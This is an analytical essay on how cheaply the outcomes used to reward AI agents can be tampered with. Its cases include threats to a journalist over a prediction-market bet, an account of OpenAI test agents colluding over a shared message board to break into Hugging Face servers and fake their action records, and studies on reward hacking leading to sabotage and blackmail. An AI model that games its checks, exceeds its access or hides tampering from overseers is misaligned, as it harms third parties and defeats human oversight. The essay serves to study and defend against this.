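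Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, reports that two strangers then emailed him within a day to ask for a correction, and one of them kept writing. More messages arrived on other platforms. Somebody circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A journalist at another outlet then passed on an acquaintance's request to change the story. When the journalist questioned him, the acquaintance admitted that he had bet on the contract and offered a share of his winnings if the journalist could persuade Fabian.

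The threats began that weekend. A man calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian would make him and others lose $900,000, and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian. He mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, set deadlines, and offered to end the matter "with money in your pocket". Fabian went to the police and published his account. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

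Fabian didn't change the report, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was frightened enough to consider it. The missile had already landed, so the bettors were trying to tamper with the record. An athlete who takes a bribe gives up a chance of winning, but Fabian had no stake in the contract, so only his professional standards and the risk of exposure kept him from making a deal.

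### Persuasion, payment and threats

The bettors tried three methods on Fabian. The table compares them, with estimates of exposure based on this one case.

| Method | Cost to the bettor | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, including the forged email | A few minutes | Low for one polite request, but higher when several people ask about the same small detail |
| Payment | A share of the winnings, owed only if the report changes | Moderate, because anyone who refuses can report the offer |
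| Threats | A few minutes, plus the risk of prison | High, because the victim has a strong reason to go to the police |

One polite request for a correction would probably have looked innocent, because Fabian answered the first email normally and became suspicious only after similar ones arrived. Reporters make mistakes and need readers to point them out, so an editor can't treat every such request as an attack.

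A reporter who sees a 20% chance of being exposed and losing $1 million in future earnings should want at least $200,000 to accept a bribe. Somebody trying to save $900,000 could afford that.

Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) suggests that the gamblers found it cheaper to threaten a journalist than to accept a bad bet. Suppose a bettor has $900,000 at stake and sees a 10% chance that a threat would lead to a conviction, which would be as bad for him as losing $500,000. The threat then has an expected cost of $50,000, so it is worthwhile if it raises his chance of winning by about six percentage points. This calculation ignores sympathy for the victim, which presumably stops most people.

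An AI agent rewarded for forecasts could use all three methods by email. Its safety training would probably make it refuse to send a death threat, but a courteous email asking a reporter to reconsider one word looks much more like its normal work. The agent could also send each reporter a different message, so that no one received the repeated requests that alerted Fabian. The developer could prevent this by not letting the agent contact anyone whose words determine its reward.

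Requiring several news outlets to agree before settling a question gives less protection than it seems to, because outlets copy each other. Within two days of the strike, an Indian news site was quoting Fabian's report. If he had changed it, other sites might have changed their reports. Footage of the explosion, which Fabian had cited in his first reply to the bettors, was harder to alter. It showed a blast far larger than a falling fragment would normally cause.

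## Computer-held scores: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Fabian could refuse to change his report and go to the police. A result that exists only as a number on a computer is easier to corrupt, because someone with the right access can change it without persuading anybody. AI agents are getting good at breaking into computers to get that access. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass the test.

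### The break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a program and must use it to break in and retrieve secret data (the flag) as proof. Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on a closed environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

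OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give a fuller account of what the agents were trying to do. They did the review for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

The agents found they could leave notes for each other on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrator-level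 control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag (the answer) for any task without breaking into anything. But their instructions said that only the intended method would count, and they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained another way. Most of their later work went into fooling that check. With these findings, the reviewers corrected a common account of the attack, in which the agents wanted to steal the test's answers.

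As far as the reviewers could tell, the check did not exist. OpenAI's scorer tested only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions, and some were. An AI classifier sorted the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The reviewers had no time to check these labels in detail, and the two motives often overlapped.

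The agents planned to tamper with every link in the measurement chain before the reward. Some built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, which would have corrupted the event. Others tried to interfere with the scorer, which was the instrument. A third group worked on falsifying the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked entries. All the fakes the reviewers found were small tests, and the reviewers saw no sign that the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer by July 13.

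Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped it. This is a single case, but it suggests that agents reluctant to manipulate people may still be willing to break into their computers.

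### How it came to light

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16 said that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its internal systems, and by July 20 it had linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion.

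OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided not to stop the test. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw it had found and restarted its security tests on July 7.

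The agents mostly didn't try to hide from people. They discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI was storing. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The chance of getting caught, *d* in the decision rule, was low because nobody was reading the evidence in time.

The review was mostly limited to the week from July 7 to July 13, so it doesn't cover how training produced this behaviour, how well OpenAI investigated, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers estimate that their data included a little over 90% of that week's message board activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but the reviewers say they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

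The three reviewers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The reviewers found no case of deliberate deception but doubt they would have spotted one. The dates and scale of the attack are therefore better established than the agents' motives.

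### Cheating on impossible tasks

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of tasks, the intended flaw can't be used to break in. That is more than the 22% of tasks that went unsolved, perhaps because the scorer checks only the flag, which lets models pass some of these tasks by another route.

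The decision rule predicts more cheating on impossible tasks, because an honest attempt at one earns no reward. The agents had almost nothing to lose by tampering, since OpenAI paid for the computing and an agent that got caught would only fail a task it was going to fail anyway. Even a very small chance of success was therefore enough to make tampering the better choice.

Some agents made similar calculations themselves. One agent agreed when others asked it to end its run early, an experiment that would reveal how the scorer worked but probably make it fail its own task. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent cancelled a similar experiment. It was more than 90% confident in the flag it had calculated, and estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its submission.

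These agents were being tested rather than trained, so their scores did not change the model. They were acting on habits from earlier training. The rule also considers one agent at a time, but these agents shared what they found. If a discovery helps hundreds of agents, each needs to contribute very little, and an agent with nothing left to gain can take the risks for the rest.

The agents tried to defeat the check they imagined instead of returning to honest work, because honest work could not succeed. A higher chance of getting caught deters tampering only if the agent has a better option, such as getting credit for reporting that the task is impossible.

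The extra time agents spend on impossible tasks may explain part of the 93%. An agent stops when it solves its task, but one with an impossible task keeps searching until its budget runs out. A difficult task therefore gives an agent more time to find a way to cheat, as well as a stronger reason to do it. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the message board.

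None of the consequences lowered any agent's score, and most of them fell on other people. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and replace stolen login details. The agents also broke into a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. The reviewers alone used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to work out what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

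### What hacking skill does to tampering costs

A tamperer needs to corrupt only one link in the measurement chain and will usually choose the cheapest:

**tampering cost = the lowest of the costs of corrupting the event, the instrument and the record**

Most of the results that developers might reward end up as entries in a database. If breaking into databases becomes cheap, all of these results become cheap to tamper with, even when nobody could rig the event itself or reach the instruments that measure it. The table illustrates this with invented costs.

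| Result | Cheapest way to corrupt the event or instrument | Tampering cost if changing the record costs $1 million | Tampering cost if changing the record costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor tennis match | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Temperature at one airport | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Average temperature from 100 stations | $5 million | $1 million | $10,000 |

Hacking doesn't make the tennis match easier to corrupt, because bribing a player was already cheaper. The average temperature from 100 stations loses nearly all its advantage, and adding more stations would not restore it, because a hacker can change the computer record without tampering with any thermometers.

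Hacking can also lower the chance of getting caught. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 secrets stored on its internal systems, including login details for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. An intruder with that access might be able to switch off an alarm as well as change a score.

Tampering is easier to notice in some records than in others. If someone changed the score of a televised football match in one database, thousands of people would know it was wrong. But a system like FutureWorld copies each result from a website before calculating the reward, and a tamperer could change that private copy instead, with the same effect on training. The public figure would still be correct, so nobody would notice the change unless the developer compared the two.

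The incident shows that a large group of agents can break into a well-defended company, but not what resources that takes. OpenAI had details of the agents' computing budgets removed from the published review. The attack also depended partly on login details that people had left exposed online, and the models were running without their usual restrictions. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

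Even so, the agents did work that once required a team of experts, including finding flaws that nobody had reported. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. A developer who decides what to reward using an estimate of hacking's difficulty from a few years ago is probably now overestimating it, even if the estimate was realistic then.

### Small cheats in training

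After the incident, OpenAI reviewed how it had trained the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the recorded time, much as English ambulance staff had done by hand, and also earned the reward.

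Nobody was hurt in either case, but OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. We would expect that from reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI has not described a comparison with a model that never received such rewards, so the link between this training and the attack remains an inference.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, suggests that small cheats may lead to wider misbehavior. "Reward hacking" is a common name for earning reward in ways the designer did not intend, and covers both gaming and tampering. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave Claude models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding tests.

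The experiment used six measures of misbehaviour. Models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share their developer's goals. In one fictional scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which was the most reliable. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't start misbehaving in other ways. A likely explanation is that a model learns to be a rule-breaker only when its cheating is against instructions.

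Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread and the remedy using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. They also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change its behaviour.

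Two other attempts found less spread. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports mixed results from the UK AI Security Institute. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports almost no spread. The table compares the four experiments by the models they used.

| Models | Wider misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Inoculation prompting |
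|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic's experiment) | On all the measures | Prevented it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Clear increase | Prevented it |
| Olmo and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Differed between models, runs and measures | Unclear effect |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Almost none | Not reported |

The UK institute's results varied widely between runs of the same model. The smaller Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another with the same settings. Its rates on the other measures were no higher than 10%. Versions that had no opportunity to cheat also became slightly worse during training, so cheating can't explain all of the increase. In a test of inoculation prompting on the same model, the versions with the highest rates in the monitoring and framing scenarios had received the prompts.

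Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to discover the cheats themselves, and the cheats were more varied. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so on unfamiliar coding tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's measures stayed near zero, apart from some failures that Kimi had shown before training. Telling the models that cheating was evil, then rewarding them for it anyway, made no difference. The researchers suggest that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a new character, but acknowledge that longer training or tasks beyond software might have produced a different result. A commenter on their post said that several earlier attempts had also failed and gone unpublished, which would make the published record look more alarming than it should.

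This dispute matters less for an agent that can break into other companies' systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the reviewers describe no intent to harm the company. In that respect the agents resemble Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which pursued a score without any broader intent to harm. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had far more skill and time.

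Inoculation prompting would not solve that problem, because the agent still cheats and can even learn to cheat faster. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* also warns that common interventions can hide wider misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. Giving an agent permission to cheat in training may avoid making it malicious, but the agent will still have practised breaking into whatever holds its score.

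## The outcomes ranked by tampering cost

A Chicago teacher could raise a pupil's test score in seconds with an eraser, while gamblers allegedly paid $14,000 to rig one baseball pitch. The table compares one example from each kind of outcome, with estimates where nobody has published the cost.

| Example | Cheapest point of attack | Outlay | People or instruments needed | Stake | How it came to light |
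|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball pitch, June 2025 (alleged) | Event | $14,000 in payments | One pitcher and a teammate | $37,000 payout | A bookmaker flagged the bets |
| Paris temperature, April 2026 | Instrument | Under $200, if someone heated the sensor | One sensor | About $1.4 million bet over two days | Weather enthusiasts and a meteorologist saw the spike |
| Five-minute Bitcoin contract, early 2026 | Event | Under $5,100 in average trading losses, if the suspected traders profited | Nobody else, but about $1.7 million in orders | About 105,000 one-dollar contracts in a typical period | Economists studied the timing of orders |
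| Chicago school tests, 1993–2000 | Record | A few minutes | One member of staff | Staff jobs and the school's future | Odd answer patterns, then a retest |
| WorldCom's accounts, 2001–02 | Record | Some false entries | A few finance staff | $3.8 billion of reported profit | Internal auditors found the entries |
| Missile report, March 2026 (attempt failed) | Record | A few emails | One reporter | More than $14 million in bets | The reporter published the threats |
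| ExploitGym score, July 2026 | Instrument | Nothing beyond computing that OpenAI paid for | Nobody | A pass on one task | Hugging Face noticed the related break-in |

Most of these outlays are tiny compared with what is at stake. The pitch is the clearest exception, because the gamblers had to pay other people to help. The last column makes detection look easier than it is because it can't include tampering that nobody discovered.

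### What makes an outcome expensive to corrupt

Tampering costs more when it takes the cooperation of several independent people. Suppose a tamperer has to bribe *n* people for *b* dollars each. Each has an independent chance *r* of reporting the offer, and exposure would cost the tamperer *L*. The expected cost is:

***nb* + [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ] × *L***

If each bribe is $2,000, each person has a 10% chance of reporting the scheme, and a reported scheme loses $200,000, corrupting one person costs $22,000 on average. Corrupting five costs about $92,000, and corrupting 20 costs about $216,000. A scheme that needs 20 people would also usually fail, because there is only a 12% chance that nobody reports it.

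The protection disappears if the parties aren't independent. Traders spread a price change from one Bitcoin exchange to the others, and news sites copy each other's reports. A hundred weather stations give no more protection than one if a hacker can change the database that stores all their readings.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees prediction markets in the United States, has asked exchanges to consider whether some contracts are especially open to manipulation. It singled out contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as a referee, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed banning contracts on a single pitch, shot or foul while generally allowing those on final scores and season-long performance, the Washington Examiner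 reported in *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*.

That CFTC proposal (2026) cites a statute that covers events "beyond the control of the parties" to a contract. But control is a matter of degree. Nobody controls the price of Bitcoin, but a trader can still profit by moving it slightly for ten seconds.

Fine-grained results are easier to corrupt because a smaller change can alter them. An agent that bets on a one-degree temperature band can turn a loss into a win by warming the sensor by a degree. If its reward depended on the average temperature over 30 days, warming the sensor by a degree for one day would change the result by only a thirtieth of a degree. Sharp thresholds, such as sumo's eighth win or the eight-minute ambulance target, have the same weakness.

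A longer measurement window also raises the cost of tampering with the Bitcoin contracts. Dai and colleagues report that in a typical five-minute period, about 105,000 one-dollar contracts traded on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin, 30 times as much, traded on Binance. If the Bitcoin trading were spread evenly, only $105,000 of it would take place in the last ten seconds, when pushing the price was most useful. Settling on the average price over 60 seconds would cover about $630,000 of trading. CME Group, a large American exchange operator, already settles its hourly event contracts on an average price over the last 30 seconds or minute.

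An outcome that covers a long period is harder to tamper with only if someone measures it throughout that period. For example, whoever keeps a company's accounts can inflate its profit for the year by recording one invented sale on the last day.

Later events can also expose a false result. Chicago pupils whose teachers had changed their wrong answers to right ones tended to do worse the next year, and an invented sale leaves an unpaid bill. A false ambulance response time is harder to expose, because later events are unlikely to show whether the crew took seven minutes or nine. Exposure can come too late, as it did for many fake reviews on Amazon.

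The remaining feature is whether the record-keeper gains from a good result. Teachers, hospital managers and LIBOR banks falsified figures they supplied themselves. Governments do the same on a larger scale when they report economic growth.

### Checking economic growth from space

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of what a country produces, and a national government agency usually calculates it. Governments want the economy to look healthy, but in a democracy the press and the opposition can question the figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares GDP figures with satellite measurements of light at night to test whether autocracies exaggerate more.

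Places generally become brighter at night as their economies grow, and governments can't edit the satellite images. VOA (2022), for example, describes South Korea as brightly lit and North Korea, whose economy is about 60 times smaller, as mostly black.

An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), sets out the method. In simplified form, the equation is:

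ln(GDP) = *β* × ln(light) + *γ* × autocracy × ln(light) + other terms

*β* is the percentage growth in reported GDP that goes with 1% more light, and *γ* is the extra growth reported in autocracies for the same increase in light. The other terms adjust for autocracy itself, lasting differences between countries, and changes that affect every country in the same year.

Suppose 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4% more in autocracies. If the democracies report accurately and light tracks growth equally well in both, the autocracies are overstating growth by a third.

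The published study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and found that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35%, according to a summary of the same name from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. True growth of 2% a year would appear as 2.7%, so after 21 years an economy that had grown by 52% would appear to have grown by 75%. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy in a *Q&A* (2022) that democracies made up only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies in the official figures, but ten after correction.

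Other things could make light and GDP diverge, such as a campaign to connect villages to electricity. In the earlier version, Martinez found that differences in electrification, urbanisation, industry and statistical skill did not explain the gap. The pattern also fits deliberate exaggeration, since the gap was larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that initially qualified for a particular form of development aid, the gap appeared only after their official income had passed the eligibility limit, before which a higher figure could have cost them money.

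The gap also depended on who could check the figures. It appeared in investment and government spending, for which national accountants rely on the government's own numbers. It did not appear in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which surveys help to measure. It was also absent in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's data standard, although governments with less to hide may have been more willing to sign.

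The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The earlier version covered fewer countries and years, and estimated that the most autocratic governments inflated growth by 15% to 30%. Economists who let the relationship between light and GDP differ for every country have found much less manipulation. The method also compares groups of countries over many years, so it can't prove that a particular government falsified a particular figure.

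Night-time light works as a check partly because nobody is paid to increase it. If a developer rewarded an agent for making a region look brighter from space, the agent could install lamps and leave them on. An independent measurement that is useful for testing a reward may therefore be a poor choice for the reward itself.

### Five provisional classes

These features suggest the ranking below, from the easiest outcomes to tamper with to the hardest. The ranking is a synthesis of the cases and does not appear in any of the studies. The last column shows where the measurements that Silver and Sutton suggest as rewards fall in the ranking.

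| Class | Outcomes | Silver and Sutton's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's reach | Scores on machines the agent can reach; approval from the person it talks to | Likes; website visits |
| One weak point | One unguarded instrument; one low-paid person's act; a price at one instant | Step count, heart rate and sleep; energy use on one meter; a share price at one moment |
| Self-kept records | Records that the interested party keeps and outsiders rarely audit | Sales, income and crop yields as the seller or farmer reports them; exams marked by the pupils' own teachers |
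| Outside checks | Audited accounts; externally marked exams; averaged prices in deep markets | Audited profit; exams marked elsewhere; average prices of heavily traded shares |
| Many independent records | Results that many parties record and later consequences confirm | Carbon dioxide levels and other climate measures from many stations |

Exam results and share prices each appear in more than one class, and profit would too if nobody audited it. How hard an outcome is to tamper with depends on every step in how it is measured, so you can't tell whether a reward is safe just from knowing that it is based on exam results.

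An outcome's class also depends on the agent's job. Self-kept records are harder for an outsider to corrupt, because the outsider must first persuade, deceive or hack whoever keeps them, but an agent that keeps the records can change them at will. A company might reasonably reward a sales agent on figures from a separate accounts department, but not on figures the agent enters.

The order of the two middle classes, self-kept records and outcomes with one weak point, is the least certain. In the earlier examples, a Chicago teacher faced an average loss of about $250 for changing answers, while a helper who understood the risk would want about $20,000 to heat a sensor. By that comparison, self-kept records are cheaper to corrupt. They rank higher here because the ranking assumes an agent that doesn't keep the record, and because evidence of the tampering lasts longer. A heated sensor cools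 within minutes, but Jacob and Levitt found cheating in answers that were several years old.

Evidence is thin for several rankings. Crop yields, energy meters and fitness trackers are ranked by analogy, since none of the cases involved them. Externally marked exams rank well because scores fell when outside staff guarded the Chicago retest, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to bribe an outside examiner. The evidence on audited accounts is far better, but it suggests that most corporate frauds go undetected.

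We class outcomes with many independent records as hard to tamper with mostly because we know of no cases of it. There may be no known cases because such tampering is very hard, or because successful tamperers are never caught. The number of people who would have to be involved makes difficulty the more likely explanation.

### Better agents make some attacks cheaper

The costs in any such ranking will soon be out of date. Better agents can find software flaws, write persuasive emails and design control software like Volkswagen's at lower cost, but better language models don't lower the price of bribing a pitcher. Because the costs will fall unevenly, the order may change too.

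The features should stay relevant longer than the dollar figures, because a result that thousands of people witnessed is hard to falsify however skilled the agent is. Better AI also helps defenders. For example, Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents.

This reply works less well for results protected only by computer security. Keeping each weather station's readings on a separate computer means an attacker must break into many machines, but if they all run the same software, one flaw may expose them all. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the classes as permanent. Whenever agents gain a new skill, a developer should reassess how hard the results are to tamper with, starting with those that exist only in a database.

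### Agents don't pay all the costs

A high tampering cost deters an agent only if the agent bears it, and the expense of a bribe or a prison sentence affects training only if the reward includes it. The table lists the money spent separately from the tamperer's own risk, using figures from the earlier worked examples.

| Outcome | Outlay | Tamperer's expected loss from getting caught |
|---|---|---|
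| Test answers on sheets the tamperer keeps | A few minutes | $250 |
| Company accounts the tamperer keeps | Some false entries | $5 million |
| Temperature at one sensor, with a helper who knows the risk | About $20,000 | Not estimated |
| Even tennis match | $2,000 | Not estimated |
| Bitcoin price averaged over a minute | $2,400 in trading losses | Not estimated |

An agent that loses nothing when it gets caught is deterred only by the resources that tampering takes. For company accounts, the penalty for getting caught is almost the whole deterrent, so accounts that look well protected against a human executive may be among the easiest outcomes to falsify for an agent that does the bookkeeping. An auditor can still reject the false entries, but the agent has no reason not to try.

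The other expenses remain because somebody has to receive or lose real money, which a spending limit can still prevent. Half of the tennis player's $2,000 compensates them for the risk of a ban. An agent that doesn't fear punishment still has to pay the player for taking that risk, unless it deceives the player about what they are doing.

The objection therefore holds for records the agent keeps itself, but it is much weaker when tampering requires help from a person who understands the risk or requires losing money in a market. The ranking is best read as a list of obstacles to tampering by an agent.

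### A hard-to-fake outcome can be the wrong goal

Tampering cost has no bearing on whether an outcome is worth having, so this ranking is not a sound way to choose an agent's goals. For example, accurate accounts can record profit made by misleading customers, and an agent rewarded for lowering carbon dioxide could succeed by shutting down power stations that hospitals need.

The ranking is more useful for rejecting outcomes than for choosing them. A number that an agent can easily falsify is a poor reward even when it describes something valuable. Before rewarding a number that is hard to falsify, the developer still has to check what it leaves out.

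Outcomes that are hard to tamper with are often also hard to influence honestly. An agent that prevented a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions would lower the atmospheric concentration by about 0.0001 parts per million, far too little for a monitoring station to detect. The agent's reward would depend almost entirely on what everyone else did, so it would provide almost no useful training signal.

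This problem is smaller for forecasting. An agent can predict next year's carbon dioxide level well without affecting it, and its inability to change the level is an advantage. Widely recorded outcomes are therefore better for rewarding agents that forecast them than for agents that are supposed to bring them about.

### What happens when the cheap methods stop working

Making tampering more expensive deters small schemes first and may leave the most damaging ones. Suppose software that cheats an emissions test costs $10 million to develop and saves the manufacturer $300 per car. The manufacturer profits only if it sells more than about 33,000 cars. A small manufacturer would have no financial reason to cheat, but one the size of Volkswagen could put the software in millions of cars.

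Preventing small schemes reduces the total damage, as long as the tamperers don't switch to larger ones. Suppose 1,000 small schemes do $100 of damage each and one large scheme does $50,000. Stopping all the small ones reduces the total from $150,000 to $50,000. But if ten of the tamperers who were stopped each switch to a $50,000 scheme, the total rises to $550,000.

OpenAI's agents show that switching can happen. They could have cheated in a minor way by submitting the answers they had calculated, but they expected a check to reject those answers, and hundreds of the agents went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

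Leaving easy methods of tampering available isn't a good answer either, because they can do serious harm. Whoever interfered with the Paris sensor may have cared only about a bet, but pilots and air traffic controllers use its readings, for example to choose runways and space aircraft apart. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali told Insurance Journal that errors in the readings can be dangerous.

The best reply to the objection is that larger schemes usually need more people and leave more evidence, as in Linfen and at Volkswagen. This reply is weaker for AI agents, because copies of one model can cooperate without recruiting anyone who might go to the police, and none of OpenAI's agents tried to alert a human.

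The objection therefore holds when an agent can't succeed honestly and has a lot to gain from a large scheme. Developers can weaken it by giving the agent credit for reporting that a task is impossible and by limiting how much reward depends on any one result. Making only the small cheats harder may lead to fewer but more serious incidents.

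## How tampering cost should limit what is rewarded

The US Commodity Exchange Act already allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", which keeps some easily corrupted outcomes off betting exchanges. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC regulatory developments on prediction markets and event contracts* explains that an exchange can certify a new contract itself or submit it to the CFTC, but in both cases must give the CFTC's staff a detailed analysis of how the contract settles and how well it resists manipulation.

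CFTC staff applied this standard more firmly as 2026 went on. Their March advisory, reproduced in Markets Media's *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026), aimed to encourage growth in prediction markets while reminding exchanges of their duties. Mondaq's *CFTC issues guidance and advanced notice of proposed rulemaking* notes that the advisory's principles, including the warning about contracts that one person or a small group decides, apply well beyond sport. In September the staff turned to "mention markets", where people bet on whether somebody will say a particular word, and the speaker can settle the bet with almost no effort by saying it. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*, reports that the staff now presume such contracts are open to manipulation and want stronger evidence before an exchange lists one. According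 to Randall (2026), in *CFTC flags manipulation risk in prediction market contracts tied to individual conduct*, this stricter requirement covers contracts on a named person's words or actions.

A developer could adopt the same presumption and treat outcomes in the two classes that are easiest to tamper with as unsafe until shown otherwise. The team that wants the agent's score to rise should not be the one to show it. Self-certification under the law has the same conflict of interest, because exchanges earn money from the contracts they certify. Shaw (2026) also blames the regulator, arguing in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that industry-friendly officials are misapplying the Act.

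A yes-or-no test is also too coarse for rewards, so developers need limits that vary with the tampering cost. Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise the concern behind the American standard, yet the Bitcoin contract became much safer once Polymarket averaged the price.

### Keep the stake below the tampering cost

The simplest limit is that a result should never be worth more to a tamperer than it costs to corrupt. In the earlier Bitcoin example, a $40 push lost the trader $400. If the push turns an even bet into a certain win, each one-dollar contract gains 50 cents in value, so the push is profitable for anyone holding more than 800 contracts. That is less than 1% of the number traded in a typical five-minute period. With a 60-second average, the cheaper way of pushing lost $2,400, which raises the safe limit to 4,800 contracts.

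Small stakes add up, however. Ten accounts with 700 contracts each would all be below the limit of 800, but a single push would win all ten bets. Together they would gain $3,500 for $400. The limit therefore has to cover everything that one act of tampering can change:

**total gain from all the results one act can change < cost of that act**

An agent earns points but spends money, so the developer needs an exchange rate between the two. In the even tennis match, a $2,000 bribe to fix the result saves a forecasting agent 0.25 points on average under the squared-error reward. If the developer subtracts one point for every $8,000 the agent spends, the penalty for the bribe cancels that gain, and any higher rate leaves the agent worse off. But if the agent answers 20 questions about the same match, the bribe could gain it up to 5 points, so the penalty has to exceed one point per $400. At that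 rate, an agent that spent $800 on useful data would lose 2 points, more than it could gain from one better forecast. It is better to ask fewer questions about each match.

This limit doesn't help when tampering costs the agent no money. Sending an email or changing a score on a machine it can reach is almost free, so no stake above zero is safe unless another part of the reward penalises tampering.

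The developer also controls only part of what is at stake in a result, because other people may corrupt a result they have bet on, as may have happened with the Paris readings. A developer should therefore check how much other people stand to gain or lose from a result before using it for training.

### Rely on a measure less than the data suggest

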